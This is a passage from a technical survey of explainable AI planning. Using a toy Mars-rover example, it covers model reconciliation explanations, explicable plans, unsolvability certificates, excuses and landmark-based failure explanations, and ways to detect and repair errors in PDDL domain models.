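The explanations were much shorter than the full patch in two of the domains, but in Logistics they had to include nearly all of it, because nearly every mistake was harmful by itself. This also made the monotonic search faster there, since it soon ran out of sets to try, while the search for complete explanations had to work through many small sets that all failed. The tests simulated misunderstandings with random deletions, which real misunderstandings are not, so the sizes are a poor guide to how much an actual operator would need to hear.

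Run time is a more serious obstacle. In one Blocksworld task, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places, 600 seconds with seven differences and almost two hours with ten. Testing each model requires optimal planning, and each additional difference can double the number of models to test.

Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also tried replacing the optimality test with three checks that take less computation. The plan must be valid in the corrected model. Either it must cost less there than in the user's original model, or the plan the user expected must no longer work. Every action must also supply a causal link. In two Logistics tasks, this version returned three corrections when five were necessary. The same can happen with the toy rover. The colleague who thinks the lamp works without a cable might expect the rover to use warm-arm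 at the base. The sunlight correction would then pass all three checks. It rules out the plan he expected, but the checks don't test for the equal-cost plan that uses the lamp.

Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* that deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a class that includes NP and lies within PSPACE. The problem has two layers because it requires finding a set of corrections and checking that every lower-cost plan fails under them. It may be easier than optimal planning in general, because the plan to be explained is part of the input and, if every action costs 1, any lower-cost plan must be shorter. Computing the full patch takes only linear time, so the difficulty comes entirely from requiring a short explanation.

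Two newer methods use solvers developed for other problems. In *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020) translate both models into logical formulas and search for the smallest set of formulas the user must learn for the plan's optimality to follow. They use the same relation that holds between conflicts and corrections among goals. Each failed attempt yields a set of formulas, at least one of which must be in any explanation, and the next attempt is a smallest selection that includes a formula from every such set. The empty explanation fails for the operator because, in the operator's model, the rover could warm its arm at the base. Only the sunlight correction rules this out, so the next attempt is that correction alone, and it succeeds. The method was much faster than the 2017 search when explanations were long or the models differed greatly.

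Sreedharan and Bercher (2026), in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, report that most programs still use blind search. They turn the task into a contest between two players. The leader chooses the corrections and carries out the plan in the corrected model. The follower wins by showing that the plan failed or by finding a plan with fewer actions. If the follower can do neither, the corrections are an explanation. In the rover's case, if the leader chooses the cable correction, the follower wins with a plan of three actions, one fewer than the planner's: warm the arm at the base, drive to the crater, sample. If the leader chooses the sunlight correction, the follower cannot win. They also tried a translation into planning with uncertain outcomes (FOND planning), but the contest did clearly better in their preliminary results.

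### When nobody knows what the user believes

All these searches need a complete user model, and people cannot be expected to write one out. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that such a model is available for robots that assist people at home or in care. Chakraborti and colleagues made this assumption to study the explanations separately, and later work has relaxed it in several ways.

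One way is to give an explanation that works for every model the user might have. Suppose the planner knows that the operator hasn't heard about the sunlight, but doesn't know if she thinks the lamp works, or if she thinks it needs a cable, so she could have any of four models. The sunlight correction is enough in three of them, but it fails if she thinks that the lamp works without a cable. In the terms of Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, this explanation has a robustness of 0.75 if the four models are equally likely. A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1, because it makes the plan optimal in every possible model. Here it consists of the sunlight and lamp corrections.

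With *k* uncertain statements there are 2ᵏ possible models, but the program needs to test only two. In the easiest model, actions have every helpful effect that the user might believe in and none of the doubtful preconditions. In the hardest, they have all of the doubtful preconditions and none of the doubtful helpful effects. If the plan is optimal in the easiest model and valid in the hardest, it is optimal in all of them, because any cheaper plan that worked in one of the models would also work in the easiest. With 16 possible models, this method took 292 seconds, compared with 936 seconds for explaining the plan separately for each model.

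The same method can produce one explanation for several people, but it may tell them more than they need. Suppose one operator thinks that the lamp works but lacks its cable, and another thinks that it is broken and needs no cable. Neither would expect the rover to use the lamp, so the sunlight correction alone would satisfy both. But the easiest model combines the most favourable parts of their beliefs, so in it the lamp works and needs no cable. Nobody believes this, but the program will still add the lamp correction to rule it out.

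Conformant explanations can also tell people things they already know, which Sreedharan and colleagues warn may annoy them and reduce their trust. The program can avoid this by first asking what the user knows. If the operator says she knows the lamp is broken, the sunlight correction is enough. But answering questions also takes time. In 19 of the 30 tasks with published results, the questions and corrections together outnumbered the corrections in the conformant explanation, and they were fewer in only four. A quicker variant guesses the answers, finds an explanation that works if the guesses are right, and then asks the user to confirm them. It produced its first explanation in under 30 seconds on every task, while the other two methods sometimes took almost half an hour.

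A conversation can reveal a person's beliefs without a prepared list of doubtful statements. If the operator objects that the rover could just use its lamp, for example, she evidently thinks the lamp works and the cable is no obstacle. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) computes explanations through dialogue when the robot does not know the human's model. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) approximates a user's model from records of dialogues in which the two sides exchange arguments.

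Beliefs can also be a matter of degree. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, represent the user's beliefs as a probability distribution and measure how far an explanation *ε* raises the probability of the claim *φ* that it is meant to support. They define the explanatory gain as

*G*(*ε*, *φ*) = log₂ (*P*(*φ* | *ε*) / *P*(*φ*)).

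Suppose an operator thinks there is a 20% chance that warm-arm needs sunlight and, independently, a 50% chance that the lamp is unusable. The plan over the ridge is optimal only if both are true, so she gives it a 10% chance of being optimal.

| Explanation | Probability that the plan is optimal | Gain | Prior probability of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | – | – |
| the lamp is unusable | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
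| warm-arm needs sunlight | 0.5 | 2.32 | 0.2 |
| both | 1 | 3.32 | 0.1 |

The explanation with the greatest gain is also the one the operator would have found least likely beforehand. Vasileiou et al. therefore add a multiple of the explanation's prior probability to its gain, and call the result its explanatory power. They also let an explanation deny beliefs that conflict with it. If the operator is convinced that the arm has its own heater, she may not accept that it needs sunlight until she hears that there is no heater. They leave open how a program would learn the probabilities, which is the hard part of the problem.

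Language models can be used to guess at a misunderstanding from the user's own words. Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, were the first to test them on changes to planning models, both alone and combined with a conventional search, and they describe the results as promising. The 2026 work on assistive robots gives a language model the user's question and the robot's knowledge, and uses it to predict where the user's model differs from the robot's. This approach needs no explicit user model, and the explanation can address any disagreement about the world, including one that does not affect whether the plan is optimal. A program can check that a predicted correction agrees with the robot's model, but without an explicit user model it cannot check that the plan is now optimal for the user, so she has to say whether the answer satisfies her.

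The operator may also be right. If someone repaired the lamp this morning, the planner's correction would replace her true belief with a false one. Sreedharan and colleagues accept that a planner can explain only what its own model contains, and leave corrections to that model to a wider dialogue. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes such a dialogue because neither side is likely to start with a complete model. The robot's model is in PDDL, either side can raise a discrepancy, and a language model processes the conversation. If the operator can reply that she fixed the lamp, the rover may avoid a detour.

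### Users who know less or reason differently

Some people have a simpler model rather than a mistaken one. A mission scientist might think only about places and samples, not the temperature of the rover's arm. In her model, the rover drives to the crater and takes the sample, at a cost of 4. Corrections to warm-arm would mean little to her because her model lacks the fact "arm warm". Sreedharan and colleagues describe an extension for such cases, in which the user's model is the planner's model with some facts left out. The explanation can then restore a missing fact along with its role in the actions. Here, it would tell her that sampling needs a warm arm, and that warm-arm and lamp-warm produce one. If she knows about the sunlight and the broken lamp, adding this one fact makes the plan of cost 6 optimal in her model.

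A deeper objection is that model reconciliation assumes a person can work out the best plan in her own model as well as the planner can. Krarup and colleagues do not make this assumption. An operator who knows every fact about the rover may still suspect that going to the crater first would be better. Her model needs no correction, so comparing the planner's plan with one that goes to the crater first would help her more.

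Sreedharan and colleagues reply that the definition can be relaxed. The program can accept any corrected model in which the plan's cost is within a margin of the lowest possible, which suits a user who does not notice small differences in cost. If the user has named an alternative, the plan only has to be better than it. Both changes make explanations shorter, but neither helps a user who cannot follow the consequences of the corrections. For her, it makes sense to give the corrections first and then show the comparison in the planner's model, which she now has reason to accept. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) works towards a common theory of the two approaches, using a logical account that relates contrastive explanations to changes in what a person knows.

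The standard methods also require the plan to be optimal in the planner's own model. Sarwar notes that the methods for known and uncertain user models both consider only optimal solutions to classical tasks. If the planner proposed the rover's plan of cost 9, even the full patch would fail, because the operator's corrected model would allow a plan of cost 6. Chakraborti and colleagues' basic definition is weaker and counts any set of true changes as an explanation if it narrows the gap between the plan's cost and the lowest cost in the user model. A program can also try to show the user only that the plan is valid, but it should then say that a lower-cost plan may exist.

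### Choosing the plan that the user expects

Instead of explaining an odd plan, a planner can choose a less surprising one. Researchers call a plan explicable if it is valid in the planner's model and close to optimal in the user's. This saves explanation at the expense of the plan's real cost, and Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2018), in *Explicability versus Explanations in Human-Aware Planning*, combine the two. Their algorithm, MEGA\*, chooses a plan *π* and a set of corrections *E* together so as to minimise

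|*E*| + *α* × (*C*(*π*, *M*ᴿ) − *C*\*(*M*ᴿ)).

The first term is the number of corrections, and the bracket is the plan's extra cost over the best plan. The plan must be valid in the planner's model and optimal in the corrected user model. The weight *α* sets how many corrections are worth giving to save one unit of cost.

Suppose an operator knows all about the sunlight and the lamp but wrongly believes that a rockfall has blocked the route between the ridge and the crater. She expects the rover to warm its arm at the ridge, return to the base and drive to the crater from there, at a cost of 9.

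| Choice | Corrections | Extra cost | Total to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| follow the plan she expects | 0 | 3 | 3*α* |
| take the best plan and tell her the way is open | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rover should take the expected route if *α* is less than one third and explain its plan otherwise. If all costs are whole numbers, setting *α* to the total number of differences between the models always produces an optimal plan, because even a one-unit detour then weighs as much as correcting every difference. Among plans of equal cost, MEGA\* prefers one that needs fewer corrections.

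Some explanation is sometimes needed even when *α* is zero. The operator with the three mistaken beliefs expects the rover to warm its arm without sunlight, which is impossible, so she has to be told that warming requires sunlight, whatever the value of *α*. In a demonstration by Chakraborti and colleagues, a search-and-rescue robot works for a commander with an outdated map. With a low *α*, the robot gives one correction and clears rubble from a path the commander believes is open. With a higher *α*, it takes the optimal route and gives a longer explanation.

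Following the user's expectations makes most sense when communication is difficult, for instance over a low-bandwidth link. It makes less sense when the user does not know about a safety constraint, since the plan she expects may then be very inefficient or impossible. The formula also covers only one task at a time. If the rover takes the longer route without comment, the operator will still believe in the rockfall, and the rover will face the same choice on its next trip. Correcting her belief may therefore be worthwhile over ten trips even if it seems to take too much effort for one.

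## Explaining why no plan exists

Suppose the rockfall between the ridge and the crater is real, and a second one has closed the road between the base and the ridge. To record this, the modeller adds a fact for each road, such as "base–ridge road open", and makes it a precondition of driving along that road. The toy rover can still travel between the base and the crater, but its arm stays cold, so no plan exists for taking the sample.

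When a planner returns no plan, the operator learns much less than she would from a plan. A plan proves that the task is solvable, because anyone can check it. An empty result could mean that no plan exists, that the planner stopped too early, or that the planning task contains an error.

### Ruling out the other causes

It makes sense to begin with the checks that take the least effort.

1. *Find out how the planner stopped.* Only a planner that has finished an exhaustive search can report that no plan exists. A timeout, a crash, a lack of memory or a limit on plan length leaves the question open.
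2. *Compare the task with the world.* Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, describe a household robot whose cameras sometimes failed to detect an object on a table. The object was then missing from the planning task, so the planner could not find a plan that used it. A misspelt fact can have the same effect, as in the truck task from Rome to Paris.
3. *Try another planner, or allow more time.* A single valid plan from any source settles the matter.
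4. *Obtain a proof that no plan exists.* This comes last because the proof, like a validator's verdict, covers only the task as written.

The last two steps may fail on tasks with continuous change. Planning for such tasks is undecidable in general, as Sarwar points out, so no program can determine in every case whether a plan exists.

### Certificates of unsolvability

At the 2016 planning competition for unsolvable tasks, the organisers had no independent program for checking a planner's claim that a task was unsolvable. To discourage guessing, the rules disqualified a planner from a whole domain if it made this claim wrongly. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, then showed how a planner can output a proof for a separate program to check. Their certificate is a set of states that

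- contains the initial state,
- contains no goal state, and
- cannot be left, because every action that is applicable in one of its states leads to a state in the set.

A rover that starts in such a set stays in it and never reaches the goal. Every unsolvable task has a certificate, because the set of all reachable states meets the three conditions.

For the toy rover, one certificate is the set of all states in which eight facts are false: rover at ridge, arm warm, sample taken, lamp works, base sunlit, crater sunlit, base–ridge road open and ridge–crater road open. All eight are false at the start, and the goal needs one of them to be true. No action can make any of them true:

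| Action | Why it cannot lead out of the set |
|---|---|
| drive between base and crater | changes only "rover at base" and "rover at crater" |
| drive to the ridge | needs an open road |
| warm-arm | needs the rover to be at a sunlit place, and only the ridge is sunlit |
| lamp-warm | needs a working lamp |
| sample | needs a warm arm |

The rover can reach only two states, but the set also includes impossible ones, such as states with the rover in two places at once. Including them does no harm and keeps the description short. If the rover also had twenty switches it could turn on and off freely, it could reach over two million states, but the same eight facts would still be enough.

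The planner writes the set as a logical formula. For each action, the verifier checks that if the formula holds before the action, it also holds afterwards. This takes polynomial time in the size of the task and the certificate if the planner uses a suitable form, such as a binary decision diagram. If a faulty planner left "lamp works" off the list, the set would include states with a working lamp. Lamp-warm would then lead out of the set, and the verifier would reject the certificate. A rejection shows only that the certificate is faulty, so the task may still be unsolvable.

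Many planners do not visit every reachable state, because a heuristic identifies some states as dead ends. The certificate for such a planner combines one set for each state the planner visited with other sets that prove the dead ends. Eriksson and colleagues tested this approach with two heuristics on 702 unsolvable tasks, allowing 30 minutes for planning and four hours for verification.

| Heuristic | Solved without certificates | Solved with certificates | Certificates verified |
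|---|---|---|---|
| h^max | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

The verifier was an unoptimised prototype, and its failures came from running out of time or memory. Even so, users of these two planners would have had to accept between 30% and 42% of the "unsolvable" verdicts without verification. Some of this difficulty is inherent, because some unsolvable tasks have only exponentially long certificates unless NP = PSPACE.

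Eriksson (2019) later added a proof system, in which the planner shows step by step that more and more states cannot be part of a solution. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, extended certificates to costs, so that a planner can also prove that its plan is optimal. Their sets contain pairs of a state and the cost of reaching it. With the roads open, a certificate for the rover's plan of cost 6 could use these bounds:

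- The rover is at the ridge only at a cost of 2 or more.
- The arm is warm only at a cost of 3 or more.
- The rover is at the crater with a warm arm only at a cost of 5 or more.
- The rover has the sample only at a cost of 6 or more.

No action can break these bounds, because the rover is in one place at a time, the lamp is broken and only the ridge is sunlit. Therefore, no plan costs less than 6. A validator such as VAL checks the plan and its cost, and the general-purpose proof checker VeriPB can check the core of the proof.

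### A verified check for tasks with durations

*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* deals with planning tasks whose actions take time. A program translates the task into a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. A model checker, a program that explores the behaviour of such machines, then looks for a way to reach the goal. If there is none, the model checker outputs a certificate of this, which a second program checks.

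The central theorem, proved in Isabelle/HOL, is that if the task has a valid plan, the network can reach its goal. So if the network cannot reach its goal, the task has no plan. The proof needs only this direction. If a network could reach its goal when the task had no plan, the checker would fail to certify that no plan exists, but it would still never certify a false claim.

The translation and the certificate checker are verified. The model checker does not need to be, because a bug in it would produce either no certificate or a bad one, which the checker would reject. Claude models wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines that extend the work to numeric quantities. Isabelle checks the proofs in those lines as it does any others.

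The main gap is the grounder, which replaces the task's variables with objects before the translation. It is unverified, so it carries the same risk as an unverified parser. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of weakness a trust gap. The grounder it presents outputs a proof of its translation, but works on first-order logic, not PDDL.

In tests on 397 tasks, with 30 minutes for each, the verified system proved 75 unsolvable.

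| Tool | Tasks proved unsolvable |
|---|---|
| nuXmv | 146 |
| TAMER, first method | 112 |
| OPTIC | 106 |
| verified system | 75 |
| UPPAAL | 66 |
| TAMER, second method | 2 |

The other tools are unverified. Of the verified system's 75 successes, 68 came from one domain, in which robots with limited batteries carry pallets. When the system failed, it had usually run out of time or memory. This leaves the user without an answer but does not mislead her.

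### Excuses

A certificate can convince someone that no plan exists without helping them understand why. The rover's certificate lists eight false facts but doesn't show which ones matter. A certificate for a large task may be a decision diagram that nobody can read. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, remark that certificates suit automatic verification more than human understanding. Someone operating the toy rover, or wondering why a space mission's scheduler rejected an activity, usually wants to know what to do next.

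Göbelbecker and colleagues explain why a planning task has no plan by giving an excuse, which is a change to the task that would make it solvable. They allow changes to the initial state, including new objects, but not to facts that could directly make the goal true. Without this restriction, "the sample is already taken" would be an excuse. They also don't change the goal, since giving up part of it belongs to the analysis of conflicting goals.

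For the toy rover, any one of five changes is enough:

| Excuse | Plan that it makes possible | Cost | Can anyone make the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp works | crater, lamp-warm, sample | 5 | yes, with a spare part |
| crater sunlit | crater, warm-arm, sample | 5 | no |
| base sunlit | warm-arm, crater, sample | 5 | no |
| base–ridge road open | ridge, warm-arm, base, crater, sample | 9 | yes, by clearing rocks |
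| ridge–crater road open | crater, ridge, warm-arm, crater, sample | 9 | yes, but the slope above is unstable |

An excuse is acceptable if no smaller part of it would make a plan possible. Both repairing the lamp and clearing a road is not an acceptable excuse, because either change alone is enough. "Arm warm" is acceptable but not good, since it doesn't explain how the arm could have become warm. Göbelbecker and colleagues prefer excuses that explain others, and these usually change facts that no action can alter, such as "lamp works".

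Sometimes excuses explain each other in a circle. In an example from Göbelbecker and colleagues, a robot has to enter a locked room. The key is in a second locked room, whose key is in the first. If the second room were unlocked, the robot could get both keys, and if it had the second room's key, it could unlock that room. They count both excuses as good.

When no plan exists, an ordinary planner can find an excuse, which is a set of changes to the initial state that would make the task solvable. The planner is given an artificial action for each permitted change. Every normal action disables these artificial actions, so changes can happen only at the start of a plan. Each change has a higher cost than any sensible plan of normal actions, so an optimal planner makes as few changes as possible. The changes at the start of the resulting plan are the excuse, and the rest is a plan that a validator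 can check.

If all changes have the same cost, this method will never suggest clearing a road for the toy rover, because the other three excuses lead to plans with a lower total cost. The planner may pick any of those three, including sunlight at the crater, which nobody can provide. The modeller can prevent this by removing the artificial action for sunlight and giving the other artificial actions costs that reflect the work involved.

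Changes that people can make but shouldn't are more dangerous. Suppose the engineers closed the ridge–crater road because the slope is unstable. An operator in a hurry might see the excuse "ridge–crater road open" and edit the initial state to match. The planner would then find a plan, and the validator would accept it. An excuse is a reason to inspect the road, and the file should change only after the road has reopened. Recording who closed the road and why, next to the fact in the file, would make this mistake less likely.

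Göbelbecker and colleagues tested the method on 68 tasks that they had made unsolvable by deleting facts or objects. A fast search found excuses for 60 of them, usually within seconds, but did not guarantee the best ones. An optimal search succeeded on 29. The fast search sometimes returned an excuse with a much higher cost than necessary, such as 5 instead of 2 in one rover task. The tests measured time and cost but not whether the excuses helped anyone.

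### The first step that cannot be reached

Another way to explain a failure is to identify the first necessary step that is out of reach. Sreedharan and colleagues use landmarks, facts that must hold at some point in every plan that solves the task. An unsolvable task has no plans to extract landmarks from, so they begin with a simpler version:

1. Remove facts from the model until the task becomes solvable.
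2. Find the landmarks of the simplified task and the order in which plans must reach them.
3. Restore just enough of the removed facts to make the task unsolvable again.
4. Test the landmarks in order, and report the first one that is unreachable, along with the restored facts.

In the toy rover example, removing the two road facts lets the rover drive anywhere. Every plan must then take it to the ridge, warm its arm and take the sample, in that order. When the program restores the road facts, the first unreachable landmark is "rover at ridge". The operator learns that the rover has to visit the ridge to warm its arm and can't get there because both roads are closed. Restoring more details can't change this, because adding preconditions can only rule plans out.

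The answer depends on which facts the program removes. An operator who knows about the rockfalls but not about the broken lamp would expect the rover to use the lamp, so the program should remove "lamp works" for her. The first unreachable landmark is then "arm warm", and the explanation is that the lamp is broken. If the operator's knowledge is unknown, the program looks for restored facts that make the task unsolvable from every starting point she might have.

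The program tests whether the rover can reach each landmark after the earlier ones, because testing each landmark separately would not be enough. Suppose the rover could drive from the base to the ridge but could not leave the ridge. It could reach either the ridge or the crater, but it could not reach the crater with a warm arm.

The same method can explain why a user's own suggestion fails. The operator who kept forbidding drives to the ridge ended up with a task that had no plan. A program could show her that the rover must visit the ridge and that her constraints rule out every way there. A certificate can support this answer too, because saying that the rover cannot reach the ridge is the same as saying that a task with the goal "rover at ridge" is unsolvable.

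In two studies, Sreedharan and colleagues asked people which explanations they preferred in a dialogue about delivering a package. In the first, 37 of 39 people chose an explanation based on the unreachable landmark, with or without one example of a failed plan, over a list of three failed plans. In the second, about three-quarters of 60 people preferred an explanation that included the landmark to one that only showed a plan failing. This is weak evidence because two of the three options included the landmark, so random choices would have given two-thirds. Neither study measured how well people understood the explanations.

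Average computing times in five benchmark domains ranged from under a second to about six minutes when the program ran without the user's model. The researchers had made each task unsolvable by forbidding one of its landmarks, so there was always an unreachable landmark to find. In other tasks, every landmark before the goal may be reachable, and the method then identifies only the goal itself as unreachable.

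### Unavoidable waypoints when quantities change continuously

Sarwar and Ray (2025), in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, apply a similar idea to hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps with continuous change. They ignore the continuous part and list every route from start to goal up to a maximum number of steps. Next, they find the longest sequence of places that all the routes visit in the same order. They then add the continuous part back and use BACH, a program that checks what is reachable within a given number of steps, to find the first of these places that can't be reached.

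In the main example, a battery-powered rover on a grid of 25 cells must collect soil and rock before driving to a base station. Every route of up to ten steps passes through cells 6, 1, 2, 3, 8, 13 and 14. The rover starts with 10 units of charge, and BACH finds that the rover can reach cell 8 but not cell 13. Cells 3 and 8 are on a slope, where the battery drains three times as fast as on level ground. An engineer can conclude that the rover needs more charge to get past the slope.

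The method took between 0.03 and 25 seconds on Sarwar and Ray's test problems. In two of the domains, the only places common to all routes were the start and the goal, so the explanation was only "the goal is unreachable". The number of routes also grows quickly. In the rover example, raising the limit from 12 steps to 20 increased the number of routes from 3 to 34,361.

The step limit also affects which waypoints are unavoidable. In a warehouse example, a robot had six unavoidable waypoints when it could take up to 12 steps, but only four when it could take up to 17, because some longer routes bypassed the other two. Even the verdict that no plan exists applies only up to the limit. A longer route past a charging station might still reach the goal, so the explanation should always include the step limit.

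## Finding errors in the domain model

In the toy rover's planning task, "ridge sunlit" is true at the start and no action can make it false. If the real ridge is in shadow by the time the rover arrives, warm-arm fails there. The plan of cost 6 still passes every validator, because they all use the same false statement. The plan's causal explanation is also sound in the model, and a certificate could prove the plan optimal in the model.

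### What different errors do

| Error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| missing precondition | warm-arm doesn't require sunlight | the planner warms the arm at the base, and the plan fails |
| missing harmful effect | the real arm cools during a drive, but the drive action leaves "arm warm" true | the rover reaches the crater with a cold arm |
| extra precondition | lamp-warm requires a cable that the real lamp doesn't need | the planner never uses the lamp, even when it works |
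| omitted side effect | sampling throws dust on the camera | the rover gets its sample but loses its camera |

If the model omits a precondition or a harmful effect, it allows bad plans, and the failure usually appears when the rover carries one out. An extra precondition rules out good plans. This is harder to notice because no action fails, and the rover takes a longer route or the planner reports that no plan exists. An omitted side effect, such as one on the camera, can go unnoticed for longest because the plan succeeds. Nobody checks the camera if no later action needs it and the goal doesn't mention it.

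No modeller can avoid all these errors, because a list of preconditions is never complete. For the sun to warm the arm, the arm must also be free of dust, the sky must be clear, and nobody may have left a cover on. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the qualification problem. Someone has to establish each added fact before the planner can use the action, so modellers leave out conditions that almost always hold. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) argues that assuming a complete and correct model may be too strong for realistic domains, and uses models in which modellers can mark some preconditions and effects as merely possible. This doesn't help with conditions that nobody has thought of.

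### Checking the model by itself

Syntax and type checks come first because they take seconds. They catch undeclared names, missing brackets and objects of the wrong type, and would have caught the misspelt road between Rome and Paris. Using more than one program makes sense. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) runs both VAL's parser and the stricter first stage of the Fast Downward planner. All four errors in the table would pass these checks.

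A modeller can also check invariants, which are statements that should hold in every reachable state, such as "the rover is in exactly one place". A program can check this without any planning, by confirming that the initial state contains one position and that every action that adds a position also requires and deletes one. If the modeller forgot to make drive delete the old position, the check would fail at that action. It would not detect that warm-arm lacks its sunlight condition, because warming the arm in the dark doesn't put the rover in two places.

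Verification tools can check broader safety properties, such as whether any sequence of actions leads to an error. They usually do this without specifying a goal, and *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) shows why this can mislead. In its example, the tool reports a counterexample in which starting an oven with the door open leads to an error. But no plan that reaches the goal does this, because the door has to be closed first. Designers who keep adding preconditions to remove such counterexamples make the model needlessly strict. The paper proposes checking only plans for a particular goal. The result then covers only that goal, so designers have to repeat the check for each new one.

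### Testing with tasks and plans

A test task is a planning task whose answer people have worked out without the model. Here are four for the toy rover, with the answers that two faulty models would give:

| Test task | Correct least cost | If warm-arm doesn't need sunlight | If drive doesn't delete the old position |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the sample | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| the same, with a working lamp | 5 | 5 | 5 |
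| the same, with a broken lamp and no sunlight anywhere | no plan | 5 | no plan |
| take the sample and return to base | 9 | 8 | 6 |

The missing delete effect shows up only in the last task, where the rover counts as being at the base without driving back. A test set should therefore include tasks with different goals and tasks that ought to have no plan.

Checking only that tasks are solvable can expose a domain model that is too strict but not one that is too loose, because deleting a precondition can never make a task unsolvable. *UniDomain* (2025), which builds PDDL models from demonstrations of real-world tasks, has a language model write five test tasks and revises the domain model if too few are solvable. It then has another language model look for steps that violate common sense in the plan for the hardest solvable task, which can catch some errors that make the domain model too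 loose.

People can also test the model with whole plans. *An Integrated Development Environment for Planning Domain Modeling* (2018) describes KAVI, a tool in which the user writes a plan that ought to work. If validation fails, KAVI identifies the action at fault and suggests changes to the domain model instead of the plan. This catches extra preconditions and missing effects that the plan needs.

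Tests can catch missing preconditions only if they include plans that ought to fail. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) uses tests that also specify the step at which each bad plan must fail. For example, "warm-arm at the base, drive to the crater, sample" should fail at step 1 because warm-arm requires sunlight. The step matters because one error can hide another. If the model omitted the sunlight condition but also wrongly required a working lamp for sample, the plan would fail at step 3, and a test that only checked for rejection would pass.

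### Comparing two models

If people already trust another model of the same machine, a program can compare the new one with it. Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021), in *D-VAL*, call two domain models functionally equivalent if they can solve the same tasks for any set of objects, even if the plans differ. Their tool works in two stages:

1. It uses a planner to find and remove redundant actions. An action that drove the rover to the ridge and warmed its arm in one step would be redundant, because two existing actions have the same combined effect.
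2. It uses a constraint solver to look for a way of matching the predicates of the two models so that their remaining actions agree. The names can be completely different.

D-VAL took less than 43 seconds on each of 75 comparisons based on 13 competition domains. It doesn't handle costs or durations, and it can't compare a model with a version that uses extra predicates. If a model has two actions with the same effects, D-VAL may prove that the model is equivalent to another but can never prove that the two aren't equivalent. This applies to the toy rover, since warm-arm and lamp-warm both do nothing except warm the arm. Two equivalent models can also share a mistake, such as treating sunlight as permanent.

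Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, use a simpler comparison that also indicates the kind of error. They take a set *P* of plans made with the reference model and a set *P*′ made with the new one, and validate each set in the other model:

score = ½ × (share of *P* valid in the new model + share of *P*′ valid in the reference model).

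Suppose the new model lacks the sunlight condition, and each set contains only the least-cost plans. The reference model's only least-cost plan, with a cost of 6, is valid in the new model, so the first share is 1. The new model has two least-cost plans, both with a cost of 5, one warming the arm at the base and the other at the crater. Both fail in the reference model, so the second share is 0 and the score is 0.5. A high first share and a low second share suggest that the new model is too loose, and the reverse suggests that it is too strict. *SPAR* (2025) applies the same two-way test, using VAL, to models for flying robots. Unlike D-VAL, the test covers only the tasks and plans in the sample.

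### Learning from records and repairing the model

Many machines have no reference model, but their operators may have records of what happened. If a log shows that the arm was still cold after the warm-arm action, the model's prediction was wrong. A single failure could be due to shadow, dust or a faulty thermometer. If warming worked every morning and failed every afternoon, the sun's position is the likely cause. Operators can rarely find unnecessary preconditions from these records, because the planner never tries an action where the model forbids it.

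Experts' plans can also reveal missing preconditions. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) searches for models that fit a set of example plans. Part of its argument is that a plan is not optimal if it stays valid without one of its actions. So if experienced operators always fold the rover's mast before driving, and nothing in the model requires it, either they are wasting effort or the model lacks a precondition. If several models fit the examples equally well, the search keeps them all as candidates.

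Once tests have exposed an error, a program can propose a repair. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher describe a symbolic method by Lin and colleagues that works as follows:

1. Run all the plans that should work and all those that should fail.
2. For each test with the wrong result, list the changes to preconditions and effects that could correct it.
3. Choose a smallest set of changes that deals with every listed failure.
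4. Run the tests again, and return to step 2 if any still fail.

The final model passes every test, but the repair may still be wrong. Suppose that warm-arm lacks its sunlight condition and that the model also records which places are rocky. If only the ridge is rocky, a model that requires a rocky place passes the same tests as one that requires a sunlit place. The symbolic method does not use the meaning of names, so it may add either condition. Another test at a place that is sunlit but not rocky would show which condition is correct.

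Language models can use the names. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher compared both approaches on 12 competition domains with randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. They used F₁ to measure how well the proposed changes matched the true corrections. F₁ is the harmonic mean of the share of those changes that were right and the share of necessary changes that were found.

| Method | F₁ | Tests passed |
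|---|---|---|
| symbolic method | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without seeing the tests | 0.87 | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the tests | 0.82 | 92% |

In one domain, both language models passed only 6% of the tests. The models may also have seen the original domains in training, so the results on a new machine could be worse. A validator can detect within seconds that a repair fails a test, but it can't detect a wrong repair that passes every test. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher therefore suggest that a language model rank the possible repairs while a symbolic program ensures that the tests pass.

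### Models written by language models

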